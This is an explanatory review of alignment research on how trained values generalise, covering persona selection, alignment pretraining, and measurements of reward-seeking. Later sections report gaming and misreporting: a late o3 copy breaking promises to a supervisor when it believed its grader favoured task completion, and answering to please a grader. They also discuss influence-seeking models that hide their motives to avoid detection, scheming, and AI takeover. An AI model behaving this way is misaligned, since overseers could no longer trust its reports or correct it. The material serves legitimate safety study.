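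Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ lists its colour and shape, w holds the ten numbers, and the matrix S sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features. The simulated agent reaches a lone object with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training raises the goal's value towards a fixed target, 1/τ. Without distractors, a full stage of training changes w to approximately

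w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of the target, and the rest of the formula divides the increase among the goal's features.

Suppose S contains a 2 for each shape and a 1 for each colour, with no spillover, and the target is 5. Training on a red cross then gives a value of 4 to "cross" and 1 to "red". The ratio is 4 to 1 because S affects both how fast w changes and how much w counts. A blue cross is worth 4 and a red ring 1, so the agent should choose the blue cross in about 95% of the episodes that end at either object.

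If a second stage trains the same agent on a red ring, the ring's value has to rise by only 4 to reach the target, because the agent already values red. "Ring" gains 3.2, less than the 4 it would have gained in a new agent, and "red" gains 0.8. "Cross" keeps its 4 even though the second stage never rewards it. Brown and Young found that old values also persisted in their real agents and hindered the growth of new ones.

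Brown and Young used the same 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents. The method's predictions were closer to the observed choices, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, than those of four modified versions and a random guess. They were still the closest when Brown and Young fitted the method to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, while one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect.

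These are toy agents, with one network design and a single run for each training history. Colours and shapes also combine far more neatly than moral considerations. To apply the method to a refund model, researchers would first need to list the features its values could attach to and know how salient each one was to the network.

### Extending facts and extending values

Predicting how a value will extend does not settle how it should. Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on ACE, argues in *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) that extending values is strictly harder than extending factual concepts. The document proposes a research programme or company devoted to the problem.

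A factual concept has to help its user predict and influence the world, and people can replace it if it fails. Scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special life force. With unlimited computation and observation, an AI could refine or discard all its factual concepts in the same way. But an AI whose goal is to avoid human suffering cannot discard "suffering", even if brain chemistry predicts behaviour better. It has to redefine suffering in the new terms and extend it to new cases. Armstrong holds that this involves moral choices that observation alone does not settle.

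A model whose training data concerned only biological humans might run a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. The simulation remembers the person's childhood and begs for a task to stop. Suppose the model can observe everything about the simulation and finds that its distress works just as the original person's would. In every training case, "avoid suffering in members of the human species" and "avoid suffering in minds that work like human minds" required the same actions. Here only the second requires the model to stop the task, and no further measurement of the simulation will show which value the developers should have wanted. The model could also restore a backup from before the distress began. It could observe exactly what the restored simulation remembers, but not whether restoring it counts as relieving the suffering or as doing a further wrong.

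In practice, people may not know whether the simulation feels anything, a difficulty the example assumes away. That is arguably a question of fact, and Armstrong's argument concerns what remains undecided once it is answered.

One could object that what people would decide about the simulation is a fact that a model could learn to predict. Armstrong replies that knowing which course humans would consider best is different from following it, so training still has to connect the prediction to the model's goals. People may also have no settled view about simulated brains, or their answers may depend on who describes the case and how. His argument depends on this lack of fixed answers, because if existing human values determined an answer to every new case, extending them would require very hard predictions but no new moral choice.

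Developers could add simulated brains to the training data, much as Langosco and colleagues added randomly placed coins. Armstrong does not count this as generalisation. He gives the example of an image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. More photographs would fix the error, but only by bringing the difficult cases into the training distribution. He wants systems that recognise when they have left that distribution in a way that matters to their values, work out which features should guide the decision, and then revise it with the help of outside criticism.

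### Whether simplicity favours good values

Optimists answer that training favours some of the values that fit the data over others. Neural networks tend to favour simple solutions, which is one reason a network that has learned addition can add numbers it has never seen. In a common formalisation, a rule k bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so a rule ten bits shorter than its rival starts out 1,024 times as likely. "Be honest", for example, is shorter than "be honest unless nobody can check". If good values are generally simpler than their flawed rivals, they should carry over to new situations as competence does.

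Supporters of alignment by default differ widely in confidence. *Alignment By Default* considers whether a sufficiently powerful model would learn human values without being given labels for them, and puts the chance of aligned AI on deep learning's existing course at about 10%. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* is far more optimistic, but bases its case on the past behaviour of language models, which it describes as "really nice and somewhat naive". This behaviour is good evidence against the cruder fears but weaker evidence about simplicity, because a model with a flawed value may be just as nice in familiar situations.

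Simplicity also depends on what a network can easily represent. "Go right" was evidently easier for the CoinRun agent to learn than "get the coin", and the models in the Deep Value Benchmark mostly chose formality over morality. Optimists can reply that a large language model, unlike a game agent trained from scratch, already has a concept of honesty from human text, so training only needs to connect that concept to its behaviour.

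Sceptics object that good values may fit the training data less well than their rivals. If a grader consistently rewards agreeable answers over sincere ones, a model that values approval will outscore one that values sincerity. Under the replicator equation, this advantage in score accumulates with each step, so it can overcome the fixed head start that simplicity gives. If the 1,024-to-1 advantage is used as the starting odds, sincerity begins with a lead of 6.9 in log-odds. If valuing approval scores 0.02 higher on average and η is 1, it draws level after about 350 steps.

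Competence is less vulnerable than values to flaws in training because it helps with almost any task. If developers meant to train a model on weather records but loaded Spanish Wikipedia instead, the model would still learn a great deal. Errors of competence are also easier to detect. If a model has learned the false rule that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with 2, it will get absurd results when it uses logarithms to simulate a bridge, which gives it a reason to find the mistake. A model that learned to be kind but also to make users dependent on it would get no comparable signal, because fostering dependence doesn't make its programs fail. Any correction would have to come from values it already has, and whether reflection would improve those is disputed. Humans similarly try to calm the surge of adrenaline that spoils an exam, but few feel any need to bring their desire for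 sex back into line with reproduction.

Optimists reply that judging whether an outcome is good is often easier than bringing it about, and the reward models that score answers can be much smaller than the models they train. They also argue that a model could learn to value whatever its developers intended, which would give its other values an outside standard to meet. But the developers would first have to instil that value accurately, using the same imperfect graders.

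The optimists' case therefore requires good values to score at least as well as their rivals in training, and to be simpler to express in concepts the model already has. The sceptics' case requires graders to make systematic errors that the model can exploit, since random errors would give no rival value a lasting advantage. Good behaviour in ordinary situations is consistent with both cases. A more informative experiment would create a situation where good values and their rivals lead to different actions, for instance by teaching a model that its grader and its users want different things.

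## What pretraining on human text contributes

A score can reinforce only what a model already does, so the same training affects different starting models differently. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites work by Gandhi and colleagues in which, after reinforcement learning, base models differed in how much they verified their reasoning and backtracked.

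Developers often tie a model to its starting point on purpose. *Value Drifts* (2025) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of RL in which a reward model trained on human preferences scores the replies and a penalty keeps the language model close to a reference copy of itself. If the penalty has strength β, the ideal result gives reply y to prompt x the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) · e<sup>r(x, y)/β</sup>,

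where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference copy's probability and r is the score. A reply that starts out a million times rarer than another has to score 13.8β higher to draw level, and a reply that starts at zero stays there.

Pretraining supplies this starting point largely as characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story that an Anthropic base model helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each person wants and knows. Researchers call a character that a model can produce this way a *persona*.

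A persona's traits occur together in the pretraining text, so selecting one can bring in the others. *What am I, if not an AI?* reports an experiment that used RL to stop two small chat models from identifying themselves as language models, without specifying what they should be instead. Most runs of Mistral 7B converged on a Catholic American woman. Runs of Llama 3.1 8B varied more, but most produced rural working-class Americans. The training target included neither religion nor class, so these traits apparently came in with the one being selected, as suspicion did in the refund example.

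### Ideals and hostility in the same text

Human writing includes both declarations of universal rights and demands to keep foreigners out, and a text predictor learns to continue both. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) tested a 2021 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had little training beyond text prediction. They gave it laws, speeches and philosophical works to summarise, then compared the values in the summaries with those in the originals. GPT-3 turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into an argument for immigration control and presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. It turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique into dating advice based on fixed differences between the sexes. It preserved the values in UN and UNESCO documents better, perhaps because their authors had worded them to win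 agreement across many cultures.

More than 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, and Johnson and colleagues suspected that the model would reproduce mainstream American values. Their study, which had GPT-3 summarise texts, is exploratory and qualitative. A weak summariser that cannot follow a text will also repeat familiar phrases, so the results are better evidence of which attitudes were common in the training text than of any commitment in the model. They also cite a 2021 finding that GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence in 66% of completions, compared with 15% for Christians. Developers can filter some of this hostility out of the data. Without that filtering, the base model can write as either a humanitarian or a bigot, and later training has to make one of them the default.

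### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues wanted to explain how post-training does this. They claim no originality for the idea, which several earlier writers had discussed, but they gave it a name and a formal statement. The statement in *The Persona Selection Model* has four parts:

- Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. This includes hypotheses about "the Assistant", the character who answers the user in a dialogue and who might turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative.
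- Each example in post-training serves as evidence about the Assistant. Hypotheses that predicted the reply gain weight, and hypotheses that predicted the opposite lose it.
- The outcome is still a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation affect which version of the Assistant appears.
- The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves. To predict its behaviour, one should ask what the Assistant would do.

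The second part is Bayes' rule applied to characters:

P(persona | example) ∝ P(persona) · P(reply | prompt, persona).

Like the PPO result, this is an old probability multiplied by a factor. Here the factor is how likely the character was to give that reply.

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its instructions confidential, and the base model gives a weight of 90% to a candid Assistant and 10% to a dishonest one. The company trains it to reply that it has no instructions. If a candid character would say this 1% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time, a single example raises the dishonest character's weight to 85%. The company could instead train the reply "I can't share them". If the candid character would say that 50% of the time and the dishonest one 10%, a single example raises the candid character's weight to 98%. Real training changes a model much less per example,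 but it uses thousands of similar examples. Both replies protect the instructions equally well, but Marks and colleagues predict that training on the false one will make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

They allow for several exceptions. A model can learn new skills in post-training, such as the syntax for operating a software tool. It can also play the Assistant clumsily or drop out of character. These exceptions are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, because a supporter can attribute almost any strange output to a poor performance. The best evidence therefore comes from results that would be surprising without the theory. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, stating that the United States had 38 states. Berglund and colleagues trained a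 model on sentences describing an AI assistant called Pangolin that responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our biology", which Marks and colleagues attribute to the human characters the Assistant is based on. But people often use these phrases when writing about sugar, so a model could repeat them without portraying anyone. A test of Claude Opus 4 provides stronger evidence. The researchers wrote the start of the model's reasoning, including a remark about hiding its "secret goal", and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips. This is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and post-training is unlikely to have rewarded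 it. Researchers have also found that the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models.

### Sixty characters from one model

In Zhong's experiment, 60 copies of Qwen3.5-2B chose their own rewards, and the results give some idea of how many characters a single small model can produce. Before the experiment, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the copies claimed identities ranging from Meta's Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". The original model also always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering, whereas many of the trained copies claimed feelings or consciousness and a few claimed to suffer. Zhong found the copies largely consistent from one question to another, as one would expect if training had selected whole characters rather than separate answers.

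The claims about feelings need care, because many copies had learned to answer yes to any question. Zhong therefore also analysed the results without the copies that did this too often. Most of the design choices remain untested. Since Qwen3.5-2B is a chat model, its repertoire also reflects earlier post-training. When Zhong asked the model to rate its own answers before training, 42 of the 71 replies that named a single number gave the maximum of 9, which left little room to reward one answer over another.

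### Changing the text before post-training

If models learn what an AI assistant is like from text, developers should be able to change the assistant by changing the text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens, that differed only in their training text about AI. One received ordinary web text, and another received the same text with about 9% of the documents replaced to remove most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary text plus synthetic stories, news articles and research papers, which made up about 1% of the total. These synthetic documents showed AI systems facing high-stakes decisions and behaving well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

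The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each a choice between two actions. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect carried over. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

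| What the model read about AI | Situations covered by the documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their good examples often show an AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it, while the filtered text contains almost nothing about such decisions. The bad examples had a smaller effect, which did not carry over to the held-out questions.

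All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to give helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model whose training included text about aligned AI made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The timing of the good examples made only a small difference. Post-trained models made the misaligned choice 13.2% of the time when the good examples were spread throughout training, and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1% of it. Adding the good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

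After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. This does not fit the simple account in which models adopt the behaviour described in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. They also found that good examples did not protect a model from becoming broadly harmful after later training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

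The questions are simple and test almost exactly what the documents taught, which is what option an AI assistant would take. A model could learn this without behaving any better during a long task with a real temptation, and models of this size can't carry out such tasks. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition and did not test whether the effect persists after RL.

### Which values moved at which stage

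Researchers in MATS, a training programme for work on AI safety, followed one model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, through its whole training. They could do this because its developers had released all the data and a copy of the model from every stage. The researchers tested five copies with 43,960 requests, each of which set two values against each other without naming them. A second language model rated how strongly each reply favoured or opposed each value on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers used these comparisons to score 265 values, much as Brown and Young scored their agents' objects.

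The base model tended to comply with harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples changed its ranking of values modestly, but fine-tuning on examples of an assistant's replies changed it a great deal, raising protective values such as "trauma responsiveness". DPO then reversed much of this, lowering protective values and raising "goal orientation", "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure". RL came last and changed the ranking least, and the finished model gave safety little priority.

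Many of these values moved together because they are all expressed by refusing requests. For example, the replies that most favoured "intellectual property rights" in the scoring guide were consistently refusals, so a model that refuses more requests will score higher on that value and many others at once. The researchers wrote a second set of requests that did not call for refusals, and the changes in values were still related to refusal, though less strongly.

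The researchers also tried to predict the changes from the training data alone. They represented each training example and each value as a direction in a space of many dimensions, using the model's internal activity, its gradients or an ordinary measure of textual similarity. They then ranked the values by how far the examples pointed towards each one on average. The predictions were generally better than chance, and 1% of a dataset was enough to make them. But much of this success could come from predicting only whether the model would refuse more or less. The researchers call their results somewhat inconclusive and suspect that their approximations were too simple.

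The effect of a dataset cannot be predicted from the data alone, because it also depends on the model being trained. In one public set of preference pairs about harmlessness, the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training on them would make Olmo safer. But the preferred answers were more harmful than what Olmo would have written on its own, and training on them made it less safe.

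The Olmo results seem to suggest that post-training can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining, while Tice and colleagues found that the influence of pretraining persists. The difference may lie in what the post-training data covered. Olmo's data included many examples of refusing or granting harmful requests, and the values connected with refusal changed. Tice and colleagues used similar data, mostly about misuse by users, but tested their models on deception and the pursuit of power, which the data barely covered. If this explanation is right, the characters in a model's pretraining text matter most in situations that its developers did not think to cover in post-training.

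### Whether heavy RL outgrows human characters

The main objection to the persona selection model is that enough RL may produce strategies that no character in human text would follow. Networks with no pretraining have reached superhuman strength in chess and Go through RL. A randomly initialised network occasionally makes good moves, and RL can build on these in small steps until the network plays in a way that no human demonstrated. Some models' reasoning has also drifted away from human language, which supports the objection because a model that was only choosing among human characters should keep reasoning in readable prose.

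Marks and colleagues accept this could happen but give two reasons to expect characters to remain central. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has, and adapting an existing character is a simpler way to fit the training data than developing a new way of pursuing goals. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data, but another in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles appeared to gain new abilities.

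A model could also follow a strategy that belongs to none of the human characters it portrays. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, it still deceives its users, but an auditor looking for a dishonest character wouldn't find one.

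*RL creates split personas* takes this further, arguing that a model with enough RL learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in each context, along with that persona's values and beliefs about the situation. This would explain why the same model can cheat flagrantly in some settings and seem well aligned in others. The author is confident that the framing makes sense but calls it far from proven, and offers no new experiments.

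Post-trained models are more than text predictors with a new main character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a task the model prefers and one it strongly disfavours. The message stopped before the result, and the model completed it with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that the user was supposed to be writing. Because these were still the Assistant's preferences, the result is not evidence of some other goal behind the character.

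In February 2026, Marks and colleagues wrote that the persona selection model had not become a noticeably worse guide during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. They based this on their impressions from working closely with the models rather than on a measurement, and they think the theory could become much less useful as training grows further. Olmo's values changed least during RL, which the MATS researchers suspect is because its RL used only tasks with automatically checkable answers. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported that a model can come to care about pleasing its grader over the course of RL. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for this effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it.

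## When a model learns to pursue the reward itself

In RL, a grader scores the model on every task, so anything the model can work out about graders helps it score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information that the model repeats when asked and acts on in its work. For example, a model that handles refunds might repay a customer because the shop charged her twice, while a reward-seeking model would repay her because it expects the grader to check for double charges.

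Reward-seeking is different from cheating on a task, or *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted. A model can cheat out of habit. For example, it may learn to mark difficult software tests as "skip" without forming any representation of the grader. A reward-seeker, however, will do the task properly if it expects the grader to catch cheating. A model that thinks about the grader isn't necessarily a reward-seeker either. As the same team notes in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, a model can reason about oversight and then ignore what the grader would reward.

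The definition covers models that pursue approval for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. It also covers a model that seeks reward in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

### Why the two look alike in training

If the grader rewards what users want, a model that cares about users and one that seeks reward will choose the same action in every training scenario. The CoinRun agent's goal was ambiguous in the same way, but there developers could separate the two possible goals by moving the coin in a few levels. They can't do the same with reward, because the grader scores every example they add, and a model that predicts the grader correctly will do well on it.

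Suppose the shop adds a thousand complaints from customers who are not owed a refund. A model that refunds everyone will lose points, but a reward-seeker will work out what the grader now rewards and score as well as a model that is trying to be fair, or better where the grader makes mistakes.

Some models reason openly about graders. In one test, a user asked a copy of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number, while a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was striking. Across tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two copies of o3 from different points in training reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The model must therefore have taken some of those actions without mentioning a grader, and someone reading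 its reasoning would miss them.

Telling the model in the prompt what its grader prefers is not a reliable test of reward-seeking either, because a capable model may suspect a trap. One model gave an answer that looked loyal to users, but it said it should side with them because graders would reward that.

### Teaching a model that its grader and its users disagree

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which, for instance, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to one style of Python code. They used a language model to extract facts from the description and expand them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. They then trained the model being studied to predict this text token by token, as in pretraining. The documents described what the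 grader and other parties prefer. They left out how AI models behave, because the model might have imitated that behaviour.

The researchers started with three coding style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a multi-line loop or with a single expression called a list comprehension. Teaching the model one preference at a time gave misleading results, because a model that learns that its grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must endorse European law, and began writing comprehensions.

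The solution was to teach opposite preferences to two copies of the model. One copy learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and the other learned the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows users scores −1, and one that writes the same way whatever anyone wants scores 0. The researchers used log-odds instead of plain rates so that they could average over features with different starting rates. They also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law that should matter little to a model writing code.

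They applied this to four copies of o3, saved from early to late in a capabilities-focused RL run that included no safety training. They trained 36 separate versions of each copy to cover every pair of parties, every style and both directions. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early copy to the late one, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less consistent on two of the other main sets.

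The difference between grader and non-grader pairs is evidence against a general change in how o3 responds to authority. But it doesn't by itself rule out that later copies learned the documents better, which would have magnified any existing preference for the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, and judged that none accounted for the change.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

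A second experiment used the same method to test promise-keeping instead of code style. One version of each copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version learned the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

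| Behaviour the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early copy of o3 | Late copy of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late copy broke its promises 87% of the time, about as often as before it had seen any of the documents. Learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made little difference when the grader favoured finishing the task. When the grader favoured honesty, the model kept its promise nine times out of ten. A similar pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

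To test their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training and the original model's tendency to favour the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. With that training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. This fits Redwood's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating more strongly.

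These checks make the measurement credible, but all the evidence of growth during training comes from one run of one family of models. Most of the tasks were short, and the copies of o3 had none of the safety training that a model receives before release.

### The attempt on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published copies of the model from before and after its RL. The effect did not appear, but the two studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

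Olmo may have had too little RL of the relevant kind. The MATS researchers found that RL changed the values of one Olmo 3 model less than any other training stage, whereas the o3 copies come from a run devoted to raising capabilities. Olmo had also been through preference optimisation just before RL. According to *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3*, the share of answers in which Olmo 3 mentions being tested rose during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during preference optimisation and rose again during RL. About three more weeks of RL, which produced Olmo 3.1, roughly doubled that share in a 32-billion-parameter version. RL can evidently make Olmo more alert to tests, and Olmo 3.1 would be a good model for repeating the experiment.

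The method could also explain the Olmo result. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and warn that finding no effect in a new model may mean only that the recipe didn't suit it. vigji trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, while the o3 experiment adjusted the whole model. But this difference is unlikely to explain the result on its own, since Højmark and colleagues also used adapters on gpt-oss-120b and found large gaps. The Olmo result is some evidence that RL doesn't always produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't show how much RL, or what kind, would.

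### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model of when training should favour reward-seeking. It divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward, which count as reward-seeking, and those that don't. For each training environment, it tracks how often reward-seeking attempts occur and how well each kind scores. Reward-seeking becomes more common when it scores better than the alternative, and each approach improves with use. Progress in one environment partly carries over to the others.

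In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it scores better than the alternative from the start and the alternative doesn't catch up too fast. It can also win if it starts with the same score but improves faster. With more environments, the model gets more practice at everything that transfers between them, but not at tricks that work in only one.

A simplified example with invented numbers, ignoring improvements in skill, shows the effect. Suppose each environment has a local trick that scores 0.10 more than the model's ordinary approach, while reward-seeking scores only 0.02 more, but in every environment. The trick appears in 1% of attempts at first and reward-seeking in 0.01%, so the trick starts with a lead of 4.6 in natural logarithms. With η = 1, a hundred replicator steps in one environment raise the trick's log-probability by 10 relative to the ordinary approach and reward-seeking's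 by only 2, which widens the trick's lead to 12.6.

Now suppose there are eight environments with a hundred steps each, and that what the model learns about seeking reward in one applies fully in the others. Reward-seeking gains 16 in every environment, and each trick still gains 10. The difference of 6 exceeds the trick's lead of 4.6, so reward-seeking ends up about four times as common as the trick in all eight. With seven environments, it would still be less common than the trick.

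The result doesn't depend on the fact that eight environments in this example also bring eight times as much training. If the total stays at 800 steps, reward-seeking gains 16 regardless of the number of environments, because every step adds to it, whichever environment the step is in. Each trick gains 80 divided by the number of environments, which is 80 with one environment and 2 with forty. Trait Selection Decomposition, Apollo Research's framework for measuring training pressures, could help test whether variety has this effect in real training runs.

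Whether reward-seeking overtakes the tricks depends on how well it transfers between environments. If only half of each gain carries over, the same 800 steps must be spread across at least 22 environments for reward-seeking to overtake the tricks. If only a quarter carries over, it never does, however many environments there are. *Physics of RL* finds that more environments can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start, and that the relation is close to a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. The paper describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including the rule that transfers add up, and proposes testing the model on small language models in which researchers can measure or set each quantity. One reader objected that reward-seeking might depend on local skill in each environment, in which case a model could do better by improving that skill directly,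 without the extra reasoning.

However, varied training environments favour any strategy that works widely, and trying to do what users want also works widely. Wherever the grader rewards what users want, this strategy scores the same as reward-seeking, so variety favours neither. Which one prevails then depends on which was more common before RL, how quickly each improves, and how often the grader makes mistakes that only a reward-seeker would exploit. Adding environments with error-prone graders would therefore be riskier than adding the same number with accurate ones.

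### Models that care about being selected

A model could pursue goals other than reward and still do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider family of models that aim to be selected, or aim for something closely tied to selection. Such goals are simple and apply in every environment. They also need less reasoning than *scheming*, in which a model has a long-term goal of its own and seeks selection only as a means to it. Reasoning about how selection serves the long-term goal doesn't improve performance in training, so it might fade and leave a model that pursues selection for its own sake.

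The classic reward-seeker wants a high score on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share one reward. Redwood Research expects developers to notice such models at first. They could run an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside an isolated system. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to release it. The test may fail if the model doesn't believe the offer. Developers can also learn the warning signs by creating reward-seekers on purpose. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic has done this.

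An episode reward-seeker could be a fairly trustworthy monitor of other copies of itself, since it would gain from reporting their misconduct and lose nothing when they were penalised for it. This would stop working once the misconduct became too subtle for developers to recognise, because they could no longer reward the reports. The risk that the model takes power also depends on how long it thinks the episode is. Few models could take power before being scored on one short task, but a model that regarded its whole deployment as one episode would have far more time.

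Other models might care only about the action they are taking now. RL often reinforces the action at time t according to its *return*,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each moment and γ, a number up to 1, discounts later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, and a model that maximises it behaves just like an episode reward-seeker. When rewards arrive along the way, an action has no stake in those that came earlier. Redwood Research suggests that such a model might be safer, because it could hardly seize power in one action and its separate actions would have less reason to work together. But it puts little trust in this, since actions that gained control of the reward could cheaply repay the ones that helped them.

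Influence-seekers want to keep shaping what the AI does. The main example is a model that wants to be the one developers deploy. It would turn down a high reward in an honest test, because taking it would reveal its motive. Redwood Research considers these models harder to notice and more likely to take power eventually, since nobody can remove a system with total control. It also warns that developers could create them by accident. If a company keeps training away every reward-seeker it catches, the models that remain may be the ones that avoid being caught.

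People disagree about how well o3 fits any of these types. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that when people first read the model's reasoning from late in RL, they often called it "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and worried less as a result. A contributor to the discussion of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that o3 would tamper with its own reward if it could, and thinks it wants to "solve the task" only in certain kinds of coding work. They still expect RL to make sufficiently capable models at least partly fitness-seeking. The contrastive experiment can't settle the disagreement because it measures how far behaviour follows beliefs about the grader, not what the model ultimately wants.

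### Kindness that depends on the grader

A pure reward-seeker gives other people no weight for their own sake. In the notation G + Σwᵢuᵢ, G is the score it expects and every wᵢ is zero. But if the grader's score rises with the welfare of party i, the model will act as though it gave that party the same weight it believes the grader does. A refund model will neglect suppliers if its grader counts only customers, but will look impartial if the grader counts everyone.

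This concern could vanish without any change in how the model represents people if the model learned, correctly or not, that graders had begun to reward something else. Højmark and colleagues used fictional documents to produce a change of this kind in o3's honesty. Further training on kind behaviour might not help much, because it could teach the model which situations graders check without changing its underlying preferences.

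A reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict when it thinks no grader is present. Redwood Research distinguishes models that always act as if they were in training from models whose reward-seeking weakens as they become more confident that they are not in training. Suppose a model would lose one point for helping a stranger if a grader were watching, but the model itself values the stranger's benefit at 0.05 points. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a grader, its expected loss is 0.5 points, so it refuses. If it thinks the chance is 1%, its expected loss is only 0.01 points, so it helps. A model that always acts as if a grader were present would refuse in both cases. In models whose reward-seeking weakens, even a little real concern for others, or a little malice, could greatly affect how they behave in unsupervised work.

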